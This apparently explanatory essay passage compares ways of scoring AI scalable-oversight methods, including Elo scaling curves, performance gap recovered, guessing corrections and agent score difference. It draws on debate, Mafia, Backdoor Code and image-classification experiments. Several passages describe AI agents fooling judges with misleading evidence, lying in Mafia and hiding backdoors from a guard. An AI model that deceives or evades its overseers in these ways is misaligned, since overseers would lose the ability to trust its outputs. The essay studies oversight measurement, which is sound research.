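A rating can be useful without being right about every pair. Engels and colleagues consider Chatbot Arena a reasonable summary of capability despite its faults. They fitted each line to results from many pairings, and some pairings will always fall above or below such a line. Five pairings in one form of debate can't refute an average trend, but they show that individual pairs can differ greatly from the average. The gains for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair average 0.077, which is a poor prediction for either pair.

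An average may be enough to compare the general prospects of two protocols or to decide which one to study further. But a developer about to rely on a particular overseer for a particular system needs to know how well that overseer works on that system.

Supporters could also replace the leaderboard with a better index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the model's expected score is:

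score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The parameter α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.77 and an α of 2, the formula gives GPT-4o 50% and GPT-5 about 85%. The scale can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks.

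This index does not use votes, so users' taste in replies and selective publication of leaderboard scores do not affect it directly, though developers can also tune models to benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked the index against estimates of the longest tasks each model can complete, measured by the time people need for them. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these times, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

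Ho and colleagues state that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its index predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that used images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. Two overseers with the same index could therefore perform very differently when reviewing code.

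Researchers could refit the oversight curves with this index, then again with a second number for specialisation. If the results fell closer to the new curves, some of the original scatter would have come from the leaderboard ratings. A better measure of general capability would still not show whether two models make the same mistakes or how a judge treats a critic.

General ratings have one practical advantage over the more specific predictor. To find out whether a critic classifies answers better than a judge, developers need answers they know to be right or wrong, and they may have none on the hardest tasks. Elasky and colleagues still recommend making this comparison on the intended task before using debate to reward a model. Developers can test the judge's habits more easily, because its written reasoning shows whether it checked the critic's claims, even when they don't know the right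 answer.

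## Whether the scales rank methods the same way

Developers could tolerate each scale's faults if all the scales ranked the same method first. If performance gap recovered (PGR), game ratings and the agent score difference (ASD) measured one underlying quality, a method that did well on one should do well on the others. Researchers have rarely scored the same methods on more than one scale, so checking this requires calculations from figures they published for other purposes.

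### What guessing would score

Of the four games Engels and colleagues tested, debate had by far the highest estimated success rate, 51.7% at a gap of 400 general points. Elasky and colleagues repeat this ranking in their review of earlier work. But a judge who picks a side at random in debate is right half the time, whereas Engels and colleagues report that random players almost never win the other games.

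A simple correction sets guessing to zero and perfect oversight to one:

Corrected rate = (success rate − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

Engels and colleagues do not make this correction, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Debate's corrected success rate is (0.517 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 3%. If guessing never succeeds in the other three games, their rates don't change, and debate drops from first place to last.

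However, guessing probably succeeds sometimes in the other games. If a game of Mafia starts with a vote and all six players vote at random, the villagers have a 1/6 chance of expelling the Mafia member. If they fail, the Mafia member removes someone at night, and the remaining four players vote again, with a 1/4 chance of success. If they fail again, the Mafia member removes another player, which leaves one player on each side, and the Mafia member wins. Ignoring ties, random voting therefore succeeds 3/8 of the time, or 7/15 of the time if the game starts at night.

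Guessing should also work in Backdoor Code. The Guard reviews a program only after the Houdini has produced a working backdoor, so a Guard that flips a coin would catch half of the backdoors, and one that calls every program corrupt would never lose.

| Game | Published rate | Corrected, if guessing works only in debate | Corrected, with guessing rates from the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% | 3% | 3% |
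| Mafia | 13.5% | 13.5% | −38% or lower |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 10.0% | −80% or lower |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

Wargames is last in the published ranking but first in the final column, where its guessing rate is still assumed to be zero. The negative figures mean that the fitted lines, extended to a gap of 400 points, predict worse results than guessing. That could happen in Mafia, where a clever liar can turn the villagers against each other. It could also be a fault of the extrapolation, because the straight lines don't allow for an overseer that keeps losing to switch to guessing.

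A developer who wants to know how often oversight will fail still needs the uncorrected rate. But in debate, a judge can get 50% by guessing because the experimenters chose to offer two answers. With ten answers, guessing would get only 10%, and the other 40 points would have to come from judging the debate well.

Like PGR, the correction can't change the ranking on a single task, but it can change whether a method seems to work. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models looked for the point on which they disagreed instead of trying to win. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. If judges chose between two answers, the corrected scores are 24% and −2%, and debate looks useless. If they chose among four, the scores are 49% and 32%, and debate looks moderately helpful.

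On some measures, a random guesser's score also depends on how often they approve solutions. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random gets 0.40. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* warned that this could favour debate, because consultancy makes judges more likely to approve. The researchers replied that, for their larger Qwen pair on programming problems, random judges with the same approval rates as the real judges would differ by only 0.011, compared with the 0.140 gain from debate. They also recalculated their results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions approved minus the share of incorrect solutions approved, on which every random guesser scores zero. Debate still led in the pairings where they had found a benefit.

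### Debate and consultancy with images

Comparing scales directly requires an experiment with a floor, a ceiling and more than one kind of score. The 2026 post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes one. It builds on a demonstration in the 2018 paper that proposed debate. That demonstration compared debate only with a random choice of evidence.

The judge is a small neural network that sorts images into ten classes but sees only 4 of the 36 cells in each image. A stronger agent sees the whole image and chooses which cells to reveal. The six datasets are handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, colour photographs, and an altered version of each that lacks the simplest statistical differences between classes.

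For the floor, they showed the judge four random cells, and it classified 60.59% of the digits correctly. For the ceiling, they trained a "gold" classifier on whole images, and it scored 99.24%. The judge also scored 99.24% when they picked the four cells that made it most confident in the gold classifier's answer. This showed that the judge could reach the ceiling, which is a stronger justification than most debate studies can give for theirs.

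In consultancy, the agent names a class and reveals the four cells that best support it. In debate, the agent names a class, then takes turns with an opponent to reveal cells, either two cells each or one at a time. The experimenters tried three rules for the opponent:

- Under the critic rule, the opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the agent's class.
- Under the rival rule, the opponent names a class straight after the agent and tries to make the judge prefer it. It may name the same class as the agent.
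- Under the late rule, the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

The experimenters used a search program instead of training the agents. The program found the moves that would score best against the judge, so an agent named the true class only when that gave it the best score. They recorded judge accuracy, which is the share of images that the judge classified correctly, and selection accuracy, which is the share on which the agent named the true class.

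### Frozen judges

In one set of experiments, the judge learned from random cells and then stayed fixed while the agents searched every possible play for ways to exploit it. The table shows the results with the agents at full strength and one cell revealed per turn in debate. Consultancy has the same figure for both measures because the agent always names the class the judge ends up choosing.

| Dataset | Consultancy, both measures (%) | Debate, judge accuracy (%) | Debate, selection accuracy (%) |
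| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 90.4 | 89.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, altered | 72.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 72.6 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6 | 64.3 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 40.9 | 42.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, altered | 31.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 |

Debate ranks first on every dataset by selection accuracy, with a lead of about 5 to 23 points. Its lead is smaller by judge accuracy, and consultancy is slightly ahead on the unaltered digits.

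Debate's lead also depends on the strength of the agents. The experimenters weakened them by making them choose at random among their best options (quantilization). The weakest consultant reveals random cells and names the class the judge would favour on average across all possible selections. It scored 93.5% on the digits. Stronger consultants found unusual sets of cells that fooled the judge, so their selection accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points, depending on the dataset. Debate's selection accuracy stayed fairly level as its agents grew stronger. With each protocol at its best strength, debate led by only 0.4 to 2.9 points on selection accuracy and trailed on judge accuracy in four of the six datasets.

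The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly kept the agent away from these misleading selections. They found little sign that it helped the judge in the way debate theory predicts, by exposing the flaws in a false claim.

Strengthening only the opponent made the agent name the true class slightly more often on nearly all the datasets, but made the judge less accurate because the opponent chose cells to confuse the judge. Researchers who fitted scaling curves to this game would therefore reach opposite conclusions about stronger opponents, depending on whether they counted the judge's correct answers or the agent's as wins.

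### Trained judges

In the other experiments, the judge trained on plays from its own protocol, with the true class as feedback. Every protocol could query the judge 1,296 times per image. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of cells. In the two-turn debates, each side considered 36 pairs of cells (36 × 36 = 1,296), and in the four-turn debates, each turn had six candidates (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296).

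Debate's lead disappeared. When the judge saw only the cells, it classified 95.8% of the digits correctly after consultancy and at most 92.3% after a debate. When it also saw which class the agent had named, it classified 94.4% correctly after consultancy, between 93.3% and 94.1% after two-turn debates, and 88% to 89% after four-turn debates. The experimenters had no clear explanation for the lower four-turn scores. On the altered clothing images, one form of debate led by less than a percentage point.

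The judges that saw the named class had learned to accept it usually, but less often when the visible cells contradicted it. They were still useful because this meant the agent usually did best by naming the true class.

Theories of debate generally assume a judge limited only by computing power, which is a reason to prefer the trained judge. An advantage that depends on weaknesses that training would remove doesn't support those theories. But the overseers developers care about are people, and nobody can train people on thousands of plays with correct answers, so the frozen judge may be closer to real use in this respect.

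The result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which debate beat consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that those consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and that human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In the image experiment, the consultant chose its own answer, and a trained judge could learn how it selected evidence. The experiment also used no verbal arguments. The experimenters suspect that arguments help most when a judge has the evidence but not the computing power to work through it.

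### One debate, two recovered shares

The experimenters report accuracies, not PGR, but PGR can be calculated from those accuracies given a floor and a ceiling. On the digits, the gap between them is 99.24 − 60.59 = 38.65 points. The table gives PGR for the trained judges that saw only the cells, using the two-turn debates.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy (%) | Share recovered | Selection accuracy (%) | Share recovered |
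| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 95.79 | 0.91 | Not reported | – |
| Debate, critic rule | 92.30 | 0.82 | 92.60 | 0.83 |
| Debate, late rule | 87.83 | 0.70 | 88.08 | 0.71 |
| Debate, rival rule | 58.41 | −0.06 | 93.80 | 0.86 |

Debate under the rival rule ranks last among the protocols by judge accuracy but first among the forms of debate by selection accuracy. Both rankings come from the same debates about the same images and use the same formula, floor and ceiling.

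The judge did badly because of a flaw in the rule. When the agent has named a class that no rival can beat, the opponent's best move is to name the same class. Both then get the same score whatever the judge believes, so neither has a reason to reveal useful cells. The judge therefore sees effectively random cells and scores close to the floor. The agent still names the true class most of the time, because naming a false one would give the opponent a chance to win.

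Even the 0.86 is open to dispute. It uses a floor of 60.59%, which is the judge's score with random cells, and the agent's answer arguably needs a different floor. When the judge was frozen, a consultant that revealed random cells already named the true class for 93.53% of the digits. With that as the floor, the rival rule's selection accuracy recovers only 0.05 of the gap.

The disagreement between judge and agent also disappears when the judge sees the named classes. Both score 94.02% under the rival rule. With the original floor and ceiling, the recovered share is 0.86, compared with 0.88 for consultancy. These shares are approximate because the judges used a slightly different network.

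### When to use each output

Judge accuracy is the right measure if somebody will act on the verdict, such as a reviewer who reads a debate to decide whether to run a program. Selection accuracy matters more if the purpose is to train a model that people will later use without a debate, because they will receive the model's answers. The image experimenters treat selection accuracy as their main result for this reason. Kenton and colleagues made a similar distinction in a forum discussion of their own study. They said the judge's answer shows what kind of feedback a consultant would get in training, while the consultant's accuracy shows how well the consultant is doing.

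Selection accuracy is similar to the ASD. The image agents always named the class that would give them the highest score, so their selection accuracy is the share of images on which naming the true class scored highest. The ASD measures how much higher the agent scores, on average, for naming the true class. In the simultaneous debates that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe, the ASD is equivalent to the judge's score. But in the image debates, the agent commits to a class first and its choice changes which cells appear, so it can have a good incentive to name the true class even when the judge's verdict is poor.

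A judge can be accurate even when the agent is usually wrong, as an abandoned version of the experiment shows. The experimenters trained judges to decide only whether the agent's class was correct. In 10 of the 13 set-ups, the agents ended up naming the true class about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the judges' training error kept falling. When nine answers in ten are wrong, a judge can be 90% accurate by rejecting everything. By contrast, the accuracy of the always-believing judge depends entirely on the agent's honesty.

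A team can avoid some of these problems by reporting both outputs. The paper on the image experiments also recommends checking, before any comparison, whether the strategy that earns the most reward in consultancy is actually dishonest. If honesty already earns the most, debate has little to correct, and the comparison mostly reflects how well the models trained.

### What each scale requires

The scales also differ in which methods they can score. The table includes Elo ratings based on people's preferences because researchers have used them to report results for AI feedback.

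| Scale | What it needs | What zero means | Debate | Weak-to-strong training | AI feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accuracy, corrected for guessing | True labels | No better than guessing | Yes | Only the teacher's labels | Only the feedback model's verdicts |
| PGR | True labels and a ceiling | No better than the floor | Yes, with a substitute ceiling | Yes | Yes, where answers are known |
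| Elo scaling curves | An adversary, a capability index and a rule for who wins (true labels in debate) | Nothing for one rating; even odds for a difference | Yes | Only if researchers define a win | Only if researchers define a win |
| ASD | True labels and a model that can argue for either answer | Truth and falsehood earn the same | Yes | Only the teacher's incentive | Yes, as a rating of one argument |
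| Elo from preferences | Raters and rival models | Nothing for one rating; equal preference for a difference | Only a model trained with it | Only the trained student | Only the trained model |

Zero means something different on each scale. An Elo difference of zero means the overseer wins half the time. Guessing achieves that in a two-answer debate, but in Wargames, winning half the time would be a real achievement if random monitors almost never win. An overseer with a PGR of zero may already be right 90% of the time, and an ASD of zero may describe a judge whose model happens to be honest.

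### Judgements of value

AI feedback fits these scales worst when it concerns values, such as which of two replies is less harmful. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), formal work on scalable oversight assumes that our true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. This implies that each question has one answer, which is reasonable when the question is whether a program works. But people might still disagree about how a model should discuss assisted dying, however much time and help they had, and then an overseer would have no single answer to find.

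Without a correct label, researchers can't compute PGR or the ASD, or decide who won a game. Debates about moral questions have the same problem, but researchers mostly test debate on questions with an answer key. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, developed their form of AI feedback specifically to train for harmlessness.

Researchers can substitute the majority view of a panel for a correct answer, but the score then measures agreement with that panel. Suppose a model trained by one method agrees with panel A on 80% of comparisons and with panel B on 60%, while a model trained by another method agrees with panel A on 65% and with panel B on 75%. The first method ranks higher under panel A, the second ranks higher under panel B, and averaging the two panels gives a tie. A better formula would not settle which panel to use. Preference ratings don't require a correct answer, but they depend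 on the raters in the same way.

Partial labels may help with some of these questions. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes evaluating models on tasks where experts can't identify the right answer but can identify a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If a model picks the excluded option 10% of the time, it is wrong about 30% of the time. This calculation assumes that one option is right. On questions of value, though, people who disagree about the best reply often agree that some are unacceptable. Researchers could use those judgements to measure how often a feedback model approves a clearly bad reply, but not how well it chooses between two acceptable ones.
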